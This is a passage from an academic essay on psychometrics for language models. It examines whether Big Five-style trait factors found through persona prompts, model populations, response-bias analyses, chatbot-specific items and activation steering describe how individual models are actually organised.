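Both studies support the objection's claim about knowledge, since they show that models have learned which traits people associate and can apply this to a new person. Neither study shows that the internal directions produce the answers that personas give. Geng and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the model uses the structure they found, and Hsu and colleagues found no causal path from the directions to the predicted answers. The objection holds even without that path, because if knowledge about people could produce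 the factors, the factors alone are not evidence about how the model is organised.

### Personas written in trait words

Persona descriptions that name the traits create a further problem, because they let the researcher put the factors into the data. For example, a researcher might use four personas: outgoing and kind, outgoing and unkind, shy and kind, and shy and unkind. If the model understands these words, its answers to the sociability items will vary together, as will its answers to the kindness items, but the two groups will be unrelated. A factor analysis will then find two uncorrelated factors because the researcher paired each sociability word with each kindness word. The researcher has chosen the variances and covariances of the factors, and the model contributes only the loadings, which link the trait words to the items.

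In their second set of experiments, Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts with 104 trait adjectives, mostly adapted from a list that Goldberg had based on factor analyses of human ratings. They set each trait to one of nine levels with words such as "a bit" and "extremely". For 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested levels had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire scores. This shows that prompts can control how a model answers, but it can't show that the model's behaviour has five dimensions, because those dimensions were already built into the prompts.

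De Winter and colleagues checked how much trait words in the persona descriptions matter. In their original set, only 8 of 2,000 descriptions contained "extroverted", and the average size of the main loadings was 0.92. The average rose to 0.94 when they asked GPT-4 to describe the personas in Big Five terms, and it was 0.95 for film characters such as Indiana Jones, described without such terms. A clear structure therefore did not require explicit trait words, and exaggerated characters produced one just as well.

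Milano and Marocco acknowledge that their method is partly circular. They calculated the five scores from human answers to the same questionnaire and drew new respondents using the human correlations among the factors, so the similar pattern of correlations among the simulated factors is unsurprising. The language model still contributed something, since congruence on the left-out items fell to 0.40 when the researchers replaced it with a simple network that received a numerical summary of each item's text.

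The simulated respondents also answered questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, to test for more than what had been built into them. The correlations with the Big Five resembled those published for humans, with an average profile correlation of 0.87. But a crude rule that links all desirable qualities to one another and to low neuroticism scored 0.82 without any model. A regression on all five traits at once gave more convincing evidence. In all ten trained versions, conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit, and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership. The results for self-esteem and procrastination were mixed.

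These tests answer the charge that the model merely repeats the correlations the researchers supplied. They don't answer the objection about knowledge, since a model that has learned that conscientious people tend to persevere would also pass the tests. Milano and Marocco weren't trying to answer that objection. They want simulated respondents for trying out new questionnaires, and the model should have knowledge about people for that purpose.

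### The default character

Defenders of the method can reply that the contrast between a model and its characters is misleading, because a chatbot's default behaviour is also a character. Training has made a helpful assistant the character that answers when no prompt assigns another. If the same mechanisms produce the assistant, the shy librarian and the furious hermit, the dimensions that separate these characters may well describe the assistant too. Lu and colleagues' experiments lend this some support, since pushing base models towards the assistant's typical activity made their characters more helpful and agreeable.

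The reply is good because it makes the model's knowledge about people relevant to its own behaviour. Unlike a novelist, who has a life apart from the characters, a model may only be able to answer a question as some character. But the reply is a hypothesis about the default character, which data from other characters can't confirm.

Researchers could test whether the default character fits the factor model by estimating the loadings from many personas, using half of the default character's answers to estimate its position on each factor, and predicting the other half. Sühr and colleagues' measurements of response bias suggest that these predictions would be poor for some older models. If a model without a persona agrees both that it is extraverted and that it is introverted, no position on an extraversion factor explains both answers, unless the personas have the same bias and the factor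 model allows for it.

Passing that test would only show where the default character falls among the personas. Using differences between personas to infer how the default character's own answers vary together may fail, just as inferring from a population to an individual can fail in people. To justify the inference, researchers would have to vary the situation without assigning a persona, for example by changing the user's mood or the task, and check whether the loadings match those across personas. The existing runs without personas don't do this. Milano and Marocco's runs differed only in their random draws, and Sühr and colleagues changed only the first answer. Sühr and colleagues found that Llama 2's answers formed two components rather than five, but forcing the first answer is a poor substitute for a range of situations.

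The third kind of evidence would come from intervening on the model. If the internal direction that separates outgoing characters from shy ones also controls how outgoing the assistant is, strengthening it without a persona in the prompt should make the assistant more talkative, assertive and enthusiastic together, and should affect its kindness much less. Hsu and colleagues tried something similar while models predicted people's answers. In one run with Llama 3 8B, the pattern of effects across subscales correlated at 0.28 with the human pattern. With another method of finding the directions, the correlation was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. They call these experiments exploratory, and the models were not answering as the default assistant.

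Even if all three tests succeeded for one model, its assistant's responses to situations might vary along different dimensions from those of another model's assistant. Adding personas can't test this, because each model has only one default character and a sample of default characters therefore requires many models.

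## Variation across a population of models

In a model population, each trained model counts as one respondent, so the variation in the data comes from differences between models. Of all the substitutes for a sample of people, this is the closest to the samples that produced the Big Five. But it can reveal trait dimensions only if the models differ consistently, and in their traits, not just in how they use the answer scale.

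### How much do models differ?

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. The paper appeared in July 2026, so its sample predates the strongest models of December 2026. The researchers chose the questionnaire from five candidates after checking how well the items suited language models. Items written for people failed this check, but items adapted for language models could pass.

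Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in the scores. Four of the five dimensions correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so across these models they were practically a single dimension.

The 3% is weaker evidence against stable differences between models than it seems, because the importance of a small share depends on what else varied. Suppose one model always scores 4.1 for agreeableness and 2.0 for neuroticism, and another always scores 4.2 and 2.1. Nearly all the variance in these four scores comes from the difference between the two traits, and the difference between the models accounts for only about 0.2%. Yet anyone who repeated the test could tell the models apart every time.

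Other evidence suggests that models do differ consistently. Shao and colleagues had nine models complete a set of questionnaires, and could identify a model from its scores and the items it left unanswered. The models differed most in social dominance, a preference for hierarchy among groups, on which Kimi-K2 scored highest.

Zierahn and colleagues argue in the position paper *LLMs Aren't Human* (March 2026) that the literature supports a universal pattern more than differences between models. Most studies they reviewed found high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism, with mixed results for extraversion. They suggest that shared safety constraints and system instructions may make models alike. But models can share this pattern and still differ. Even if every model scores above 4 for agreeableness, some can score reliably higher than others.

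The correlations of 0.92 are a bigger problem for the Big Five, because traits that correlate so strongly are barely distinct. Training may explain these correlations. Zierahn and colleagues found that tuned models' scores had shifted towards socially desirable traits compared with their base versions. Such a shift can create a correlation by itself. If tuned models score higher than base models on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, the two traits will correlate across the whole sample even if they are unrelated within each group. The resulting factor would separate tuned models from base models, and might not appear in a sample of only tuned models.

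### Traits and answering habits

A habit of choosing high or low numbers can also make several trait scores rise and fall together, especially if most items are forward-keyed. Meyer and colleagues separated this response bias from the traits in their 56 models. They start from an equation for respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The keying $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward-keyed item and $-1$ for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias $b_i$ is positive for a respondent who tends to choose high numbers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

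Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. A respondent's mean answer is then about $\theta_i + b_i$ for forward-keyed items and $2m - \theta_i + b_i$ for reverse-keyed items. Half the difference between the means therefore isolates the trait, and half their sum isolates the bias:

$$\hat{\theta}_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_{f,i} - \bar{R}_{r,i}), \qquad \hat{b}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_{f,i} + \bar{R}_{r,i}) - m$$

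Suppose a model answers extraversion items on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, averaging 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is $3 + (4.2 - 3.8)/2 = 3.2$, and its bias estimate is $(4.2 + 3.8)/2 - 3 = 1.0$. The model is almost neutral on extraversion but chooses answers one point too high. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score it 4.2 and call it extraverted. With only the reverse-keyed items, the flipped score would be $6 - 3.8 = 2.2$, and the model would look introverted.

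To find out which component dominates the differences between respondents, Meyer and colleagues correlate the two means across the whole sample. If trait and bias are independent, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the covariance of the two means is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. Leaving noise aside, each mean has a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2$. The correlation and the share of the variance due to bias are therefore

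$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation of $-1$ means respondents differ only in the trait, and a correlation of $+1$ means they differ only in bias. The table shows the correlations for a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues gave the models each item in a new conversation, and the human answers came from an existing archive.

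| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of 84% in models and 9% in people. Across all five traits, the share ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people. Five of the models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 8B, gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations range from 0.55 to 0.74, so the bias share is still about 78% to 87%. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models handle unreliably, but leaving out the items with negations hardly changed the results.

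The bias share measures how much of the difference between models comes from bias, not how much of one model's answers is bias. If every model had a trait level of exactly 4.5 and their biases ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, the bias share would be 100%, even though each answer depended almost entirely on the item's content. That didn't happen here, since most models' trait estimates were near the midpoint, but it could happen in a sample of highly tuned models that all describe themselves as kind and calm.

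The 81–90% is mostly a result about small and medium-sized open models. The 46 open models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and half had fewer than about 7.5 billion. The ten proprietary models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. The average size of the bias across several personality and risk questionnaires and two gambling tasks was 0.48 for the open models, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.09 for the average human profile. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. Ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate, but they also differed more in bias than people do.

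Meyer and colleagues also show how bias can look like a reliable trait. Suppose models differ only in bias, and any two items have a correlation of $r$. After a researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, two items with the same keying still correlate at $r$, but two items with opposite keying correlate at $-r$. If a share $p$ of a long questionnaire is reverse-keyed, the average correlation is about

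$$r(1 - 2p)^2$$

This equals $r$ when all items are forward-keyed, a quarter of $r$ when a quarter are reverse-keyed, and zero when half are. The models' answers came close to this pattern. Across 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. On scales with almost no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good or excellent. A factor analysis of such a scale could find a strong factor across models that was unrelated to the scale's topic.

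Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are artifacts of the instrument, "not properties of the models themselves". That is right about the profiles, but it doesn't hold for the models' bias toward high or low numbers. Their own checks show that a model's bias is stable in direction and size, at least within one kind of questionnaire. The bias is therefore a fairly lasting tendency that differs between models, although "agreeableness" would be the wrong name for it. Training models to please users can't easily explain it, because some models choose numbers that are too high and others too low.

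The estimate of bias also captures any influence that moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in the same direction, including influences that depend on content. For example, a model that avoids claiming human feelings might disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", because both seem to presuppose feelings. The formula would give it a negative bias. This could account for part of the bias on personality items, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in choices between gambles labelled A and B.

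### A shared dimension across 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* provides evidence for such a tendency. Hubert Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The questionnaires covered topics including anxiety, empathy, self-esteem, mindfulness and political attitudes. Each prompt contained a single item and didn't say who the respondent was supposed to be.

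The researchers gave each model one score per questionnaire, based on the leading dimension in the models' own answers instead of the usual human scoring. They then computed principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variance as possible. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores, and the second explained 12.0%. If the scores were unrelated, the first component would explain only about 8% in a sample of 50 models.

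The 47.1% refers to these summary scores, and a single score leaves out much of each questionnaire. On a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, for example, the leading component explained 30.4% of the variance in the answers, and the analysis retained ten more components. If one general tendency is prominent in many questionnaires, using the leading component of each will also tend to select that tendency repeatedly. Some scores are based on very little data. Only two models answered every item of a questionnaire about coping with stress, so the researchers set the other 48 models' scores to zero.

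Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" because they think it partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. To test this, they had three psychology interns rate items on six properties. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones, and the association with desirability was stronger. Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly, and in which direction, items were related to the component. That figure describes differences between items, not differences between models.

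The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human. On some items, including ones about mental imagery and empathy, the models then disagreed with each other much less. A score based mainly on such items correlated at 0.864 with the component. This correlation may not be strong support, because the score averages answers using only positive weights, so a habit of choosing high numbers would probably also raise the score. Such a habit can't fully explain the component, because then all items would correlate with it in the same direction. Models high on the component agreed more that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset, but agreed less with some items about worry and loneliness.

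There is good evidence that one broad tendency accounts for many of the differences between models, but its meaning is only partly clear. It may overlap with Meyer and colleagues' response bias and Zierahn and colleagues' merged dimension. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring all three in the same models.

### Items written for language models

These studies may have failed because they used questions about human lives. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as unsolicited disclaimers and refusals of harmless requests, and giving them to 25 models from 17 developers. The models, all available in early 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

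The factor analysis covered the 240 items that the models rated on a five-point scale. Contreras weighted each model's 30 repetitions so that the model still counted as one respondent. The analysis produced five factors:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
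- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

These factors don't simply repeat the Big Five. None of them had a statistically significant correlation with Big Five scores after correction for multiple comparisons.

The factors from the first 15 repetitions matched those from the last 15, with a Tucker congruence of at least 0.957. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so the match shows that the models answered consistently, but a different set of models might still produce different factors. Leaving out each developer in turn was a better test. At least 90% of the 100 items that Contreras had kept stayed on their original factors each time, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

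The evidence for exactly five factors is weaker than the evidence for the factors themselves. A standard test suggested many more, but Contreras attributed this to the method of measurement, then compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. In a strict confirmatory analysis, the five-factor model scored 0.53 on a fit index where 0.95 is a common standard.

To compare the models' answers with their behaviour, Contreras had them respond to 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each. People rated 300 of these 2,500 responses on the five factors. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings averaged only 0.09 across the factors. Disagreement among the raters limited how high the correlations could be, but they could still have reached 0.55 to 0.78.

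The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for guardedness, the factor on which human ratings were most reliable. Even for verbosity, models that described themselves as wordier hardly wrote more words, with a correlation of 0.12. Estimates for single factors are rough with so few models, and Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average across factors is more informative because its confidence interval has an upper bound of 0.18.

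Three language models also rated the responses. Their ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the rated models' self-descriptions, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.18. Someone who had checked the questionnaire using only language models could have concluded that the responsiveness scale was valid.

Better questionnaire items revealed dimensions in how these models describe themselves, but a buyer who wants the less guarded of two chatbots would still need samples of their responses.

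### Models as a sample

All these studies have far fewer respondents than the human studies behind the Big Five. With 25 models, the estimated correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.20, compared with 0.13 for 56 models and 0.06 for 244. Contreras's 240 items have 28,680 pairwise correlations, but 25 models can vary along at most 24 dimensions once the item averages are subtracted.

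These calculations treat the models as independent, which they aren't. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so another model may add little new information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this with rough numerical estimates instead of personality items. When 15 small models estimated the same quantities, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. If $N$ answers have an average correlation of $r$, they are worth

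$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)r}$$

independent ones. Thirty answers from different models were therefore worth about 1.65, and no number of additional models would raise this above 1.69.

Shared errors are a serious problem for anyone who averages over models to learn how models in general answer. They matter less for factor analysis, because an error that all models share changes only an item's average, which the analysis subtracts. It is a bigger problem for factor analysis when only some models in a sample resemble each other. If 50 models come from ten families, and the members of each family answer identically, the sample contains only ten different rows. The standard error of the correlation between two unrelated items is then about 0.33, compared with 0.14 for 50 independent models.

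Real model families vary in how similar their members are. In the study of numerical estimates, errors were not detectably more similar within families than between them. On Plisiecki and colleagues' component, where scores ranged from about −10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34. But the two Claude models in Shao and colleagues' study were nearly identical. Counting every model as independent therefore overstates the effective sample size, while counting each family once would discard real differences.

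It is also unclear what population these samples represent. For open models, Meyer and colleagues followed a clear rule and included nearly every tuned model of a common type on Hugging Face with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Under such a rule, a developer who publishes six sizes of a model contributes six respondents, while a chatbot that millions of people use contributes one or none. Weighting models by their number of users would give a different population and perhaps different factors. Neither choice is wrong, but the factors found describe the population that the researcher chose.

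Unanswered items change the sample further. Models in Shao and colleagues' study gave no valid answer to 13% of the items, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave none to 38%. Missing answers were more common for extraversion and emotional stability than for social dominance. Plisiecki and colleagues estimated each questionnaire's leading dimension using only models that had answered every item, which left nine models for an anxiety questionnaire. If those nine were unusually willing to claim feelings, the estimate may not apply to the other 41.

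Samples of models also go out of date much faster than samples of people. A norm table for adults may be useful for a decade or more, but developers can replace most of the models in a sample within a year or two. New models could keep the same factors while their average scores change, as happens with human norms. But if the factors come from how developers tune models, a change in tuning could change the factors too. Researchers would have to repeat the analysis with each generation, because a new model might not fit the factors found in earlier ones.

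### From many models to one

Suppose researchers overcame all these problems by testing 1,000 reasonably independent models with balanced items, finding the same factors in every new sample, and showing that the scores predict how people rate the models' behaviour. They could then say that a model is more guarded than 90% of models, and a company could expect it to refuse more ambiguous requests than most. This would be a proper norm-referenced score with a suitable comparison group.

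We would learn little about how a single model's behaviour is organised from a dimension found across many models. The same problem arises with people, because a dimension that describes differences between people may not describe how one person varies from day to day. For a model, the corresponding variation is from situation to situation. The table shows invented counts of words and disclaimers in the responses of three models.

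| Model | Medical question | Short story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words, 2 disclaimers | 300 words, 0 disclaimers | 200 words, 1 disclaimer |
| B | 300 words, 4 disclaimers | 500 words, 2 disclaimers | 400 words, 3 disclaimers |
| C | 500 words, 6 disclaimers | 700 words, 4 disclaimers | 600 words, 5 disclaimers |

Models that write longer responses on average also use more disclaimers, and the correlation across the models' averages is 1. Within each model, however, the longer response has fewer disclaimers. A researcher who gave every model only the medical question would not see this reversal, no matter how many models they tested.

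Real models can differ in this respect. In Kocielnik and colleagues' honesty task, stated attitude and behaviour rose together within the average model, but the correlation between them within Claude 3.7 Sonnet was −0.73.

Evidence about how the factor arises could make it more plausible that a factor found across many models also applies to a single one. For example, researchers might give several models the same additional training and find that verbosity and disclaimers increase together in every model. The factor would then have a known cause in training, and the researchers could expect the same training to have a similar effect on another model. But a model's position on the factor could stay fixed after training, in which case the factor would not describe how that model's behavior varies from one situation to the next. To find out, researchers would have to observe the model in many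 situations and compare the factor loadings from those observations with the loadings found across models.

The bias estimate needs no such step because it describes a single model. The model with means of 4.2 and 3.8 has a bias estimate of 1.0 regardless of how other models answer. Calculating it takes only the model's own answers and the keying of the items, and zero is meaningful without a reference group. The bias share of 81–90% can only be calculated for a sample of models.

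## Describing one model without borrowed trait dimensions

The bias estimate is a number that describes a single model without a reference group or a set of factors. Researchers can also describe one model in other ways that don't rely on human trait dimensions, though some of these require comparing it with other models.

### How often a model does something

Suppose a researcher tells a chatbot 200 false claims about geography, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and it agrees with 58 of them. Its rate of agreement is 29%. In general, if $p_j$ is the probability that a model shows some behaviour on task $j$, its rate over $n$ tasks is

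$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

The formula for a behaviour's rate uses no data from other models, and a rate of zero means the behaviour never occurs. To report such a rate, a researcher needs a definition of the behaviour that different people would apply in the same way, a list of tasks, and a record of the model's version and settings.

The rate depends on the tasks as much as on the model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to treating benchmark scores as measurements of general intelligence. One of their examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that answers 90% of these law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions correctly scores 84% across both subjects. A model with those percentages reversed scores 56%. If the subjects had equal numbers of questions, both models would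 score 70%.

The rates at which models leave items unanswered show the same dependence in real data. In April 2026, Shao and colleagues sent nine models 157 questionnaire items, five times in Chinese and five times in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 44.90% of the items in English and 30.71% in Chinese. Across all nine models, the rate was 17.76% for a Big Five questionnaire but below 3.1% for questionnaires on social dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. A researcher using only those three would have concluded that these models answer almost everything.

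The measured rate of a behaviour also depends on how the behaviour is defined. Shao and colleagues counted an item as unanswered only after five failed attempts. If a model fails each attempt independently with a probability of 0.8, it fails all five with a probability of $0.8^5$, so its rate is about 33% under this definition. The rate would be 80% if only first attempts counted.

More queries don't make up for a narrow set of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2's overall rate of 37.81% comes from 1,570 queries, which would give a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points if they were independent. But the queries cover only 157 items. If each item always gave the same result, repeating it would add no information, and the standard error for other items of the same kind would be about 3.9 points. Neither standard error applies to a different kind of task, such as requests for medical advice.

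A rate also doesn't explain the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model's answers to questions about its intentions in a specific task sometimes predicted its behaviour better than its Big Five scores did, but a researcher who can observe the behaviour directly usually needs neither measure.

### What a model does in which situation

A single rate can hide how behaviour depends on circumstances. Suppose two chatbots each agree with 30% of false claims. One agrees with 50% of false claims from users who say they are experts and 10% of those from users who seem upset, while the other does the reverse. A hospital choosing between them would want to know about this difference.

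In 1995 the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that people's personalities show in such patterns, known as if–then signatures. A signature describes what a person does in each kind of situation. On this view, someone who is talkative in seminars and silent at parties is consistent as long as the pattern recurs. Ana and Ben have different signatures because they react differently to a reference book, even though they give way equally often in ordinary disagreements.

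A language model's signature is a list of rates, one for each kind of situation. A researcher needs several different tasks of each kind to establish the signature, then new tasks to check that the pattern recurs. The prompt has to stay the same or be treated as part of the situation, the "if". *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same assigned personality gave different impressions of the Big Five traits depending on the role and speaking style assigned with it.

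Kriegmair and Wulff looked for stable patterns of this kind in word ratings. Their paper, from April 2026, covers ten open models with 14 to 235 billion parameters, including Qwen3-235B, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120b. The models rated 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, how funny, how concrete, and how masculine or feminine each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, always in a new conversation, which gave 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, Kriegmair and Wulff split the rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on repetition $k$ into

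$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\tau_i$ is the models' consensus about the word. The model's bias, $\beta_j$, is its tendency to give high or low ratings to all words. The idiosyncrasy $\iota_{ij}$ is what remains of this model's typical rating of this word after removing the consensus and the bias, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. (Kriegmair and Wulff call $\tau_i$ "trait", but it describes a word, not a model.)

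In this invented example, two models rate how funny two words are, from 1 to 5, without noise.

| | "Waffle" | "Invoice" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The consensus rating for "waffle" is 1 point above the overall average of 3.5, and model A's bias is −0.5, so its predicted rating is $3.5 + 1 - 0.5 = 4$. Model A gave a 5, so its idiosyncrasy for "waffle" is +1. For "invoice" it is −1.

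In the real data, idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. Consensus accounted for 32.1%, and bias and noise for the rest. When Kriegmair and Wulff ran the same analysis on data they had simulated without any idiosyncrasy, the share attributed to it by chance was always below 0.033%.

They then tested whether a model's idiosyncrasies on different scales are related. For each model, they used its deviations on 13 scales to predict its deviations on the remaining one, then tried the same prediction with other models' deviations. A model's own deviations explained on average 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as another model's, depending on the model. With the raw ratings, which include consensus and bias, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49.

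This is strong evidence that models differ in more than how they use a scale, but it is less clear that the differences amount to character. If one model interprets "bat" as the animal and the others interpret it as a baseball bat, its ratings will differ on several scales at once. Each scale also had a fixed prompt wording, so the measured idiosyncrasy includes any effect of pairing a particular word with a particular prompt. Kriegmair and Wulff argue that ratings of nearly the whole vocabulary indicate how a model would evaluate almost any situation. That is a big step from rating single words, and they leave open whether the differences persist in context or predict behaviour.

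The method also requires other models for comparison. If model B in the table also rated "waffle" 5 and "invoice" 1, model A's idiosyncrasies would both be zero, although its own ratings had not changed. Model A's ratings alone show that it rates "waffle" as funny and "invoice" as not funny, but whether that pattern is unusual also depends on the models compared with it.

### Recognising a model from its answers

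To test how distinctive their nine models' answers were, Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on all but one run of the questionnaires, then used them to predict which model had produced each set of answers in the remaining run. The predictions were right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Adding which items the model had left unanswered raised the best result to about 84%. Classifiers trained on answers in one language and tested on the other reached 78% at best.

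This recognition shows that each model's answers are stable and differ from the other models' answers, but not that they have a trait structure. If nine models each had a fixed answer to each of the 157 items, and every answer had been chosen by rolling a die, a classifier could recognise each model perfectly, but the items would have no common factors beyond chance. The runs can't reveal a structure within each model either. Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request under the same instructions, so a model's answers to different items could not rise and fall together.

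A classifier can also recognise a model by something unrelated to the content of the questions, so a correct guess is not necessarily evidence about the model's traits. From the unanswered items alone, guesses were correct 67% to 78% of the time. Kriegmair and Wulff describe a classifier that identified models from their text with 97% accuracy, mostly from characteristic phrases and formatting.

### Measuring an attribute with different items

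Both studies gave every model the same items. Nesselroade and Molenaar (2022) argue in *On Standardized Measurement in Behavioral Science* that the same item may not measure the same thing in different individuals. When two people call themselves "anxious", one may be worried and the other eager. "How well do you play tennis?" is a poor question for comparing the sporting skills of a tennis player and a footballer. Asking each about their favourite sport may work better.

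They recommend the idiographic filter, a method that lets the loadings differ between individuals but requires the relations among the factors to be the same. For person $i$, the covariances over time are

$$\Sigma_{W,i} = \Lambda_i \Psi \Lambda_i^{\top} + \Theta_i$$

The loadings $\Lambda_i$ are personal and the factor covariances $\Psi$ are shared. Weak invariance is the reverse, with shared loadings and personal factor covariances.

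Nesselroade and Molenaar illustrate the filter with mood ratings from five pregnant women, made daily on more than 100 occasions. A model with shared factor covariances fitted their ratings better than one with shared loadings. The women's loadings were still similar enough for the researchers to interpret the factors as the same moods in all five.

The idea is attractive for language models because they might show the same trait in different ways. One chatbot might show deference by changing its answer when a user objects, and another by keeping its answer but praising the user's reasoning. A test that counted only changed answers would miss the second chatbot's deference. With the filter, researchers could use different items for each chatbot and check whether deference had the same relations to traits such as caution and verbosity in both.

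Borsboom and Dolan (2007), in *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter*, deny that equal relations with other variables can show two factors to be the same attribute. Adults shrink slightly as they age, so height and weight are negatively correlated over time in someone who steadily gains weight and positively correlated in someone who steadily loses it. A tape measure still measures height in both people. In another of their examples, alcohol makes Borsboom more sociable and Dolan less so, so a correct measure of sociability would correlate positively with drinking in Borsboom and negatively in Dolan.

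Different attributes can also be related in the same way. Worry and tiredness might correlate at 0.5 in one person, and hunger and irritability at 0.5 in another. Nesselroade and Molenaar reply in effect that using more factors makes it less likely that different attributes will be mistaken for the same ones. Five factors have ten correlations to match, and two have only one. A single factor has none, so the filter can't establish that deference, measured on its own with different items, is the same attribute in two chatbots. Researchers must also restrict some of the loadings, because if all of them are free, it is always possible to transform each individual's factors until the correlations match across individuals.

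The objection is convincing against the claim that two individuals share an attribute, but a researcher can still choose items that suit one chatbot and use them to describe its behavior. To find out whether deference has the same source in two chatbots, the researcher would have to examine what produces it in each.

### Changing a model's internal activity

Borsboom and his co-authors held that a causal claim about one person needs a model of the processes in that person. Nobody has a complete model of this kind for a large language model, but researchers can alter its internal activity and observe what changes. They often use persona vectors, which are directions in the internal activity that correspond to character traits. To find one, they record the activity while the model processes texts that express a trait and texts that express its opposite. The difference between the two averages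 is the vector $v$. They then add it to the activity $h$ while the model writes an answer:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ is positive to increase the trait and negative to reduce it. The effect on a behaviour $b$ is

$$\Delta_b(\alpha) = E[b \mid h + \alpha v] - E[b \mid h]$$

The weights, prompts and tasks are the same with and without the added activity, so the activity must have caused any difference that isn't due to random sampling. Measuring many behaviours shows which ones change together in response to a single internal change, and this can be done within one model, without a sample of people or other models.

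In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) carried out such experiments with tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families. For each Big Five trait, they built a direction from 500 first-person statements that express the trait, such as "I like to see the best in others", and 500 that express its opposite. They applied each direction at ten strengths while the model described what it would do in everyday situations, and scored the answers on all five traits. The score for the targeted trait usually changed almost linearly with strength.

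The other traits changed as well. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. None of the 13 models in this analysis showed the whole pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as they tend to in people, in only one.

Blas and colleagues count 46% of the expected relations as present and see a possible gap between what the models have learned and human psychology. But a relation counted only if all of its correlations (up to four) had the right sign: two from steering one trait up and down, and two from steering the other. Four random signs would all be right about 6% of the time. The result therefore suggests a partial resemblance to people that differs from model to model. Some of this resemblance may come from shared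 wording, since the classifiers that scored the answers were trained on the same statements used to derive the directions.

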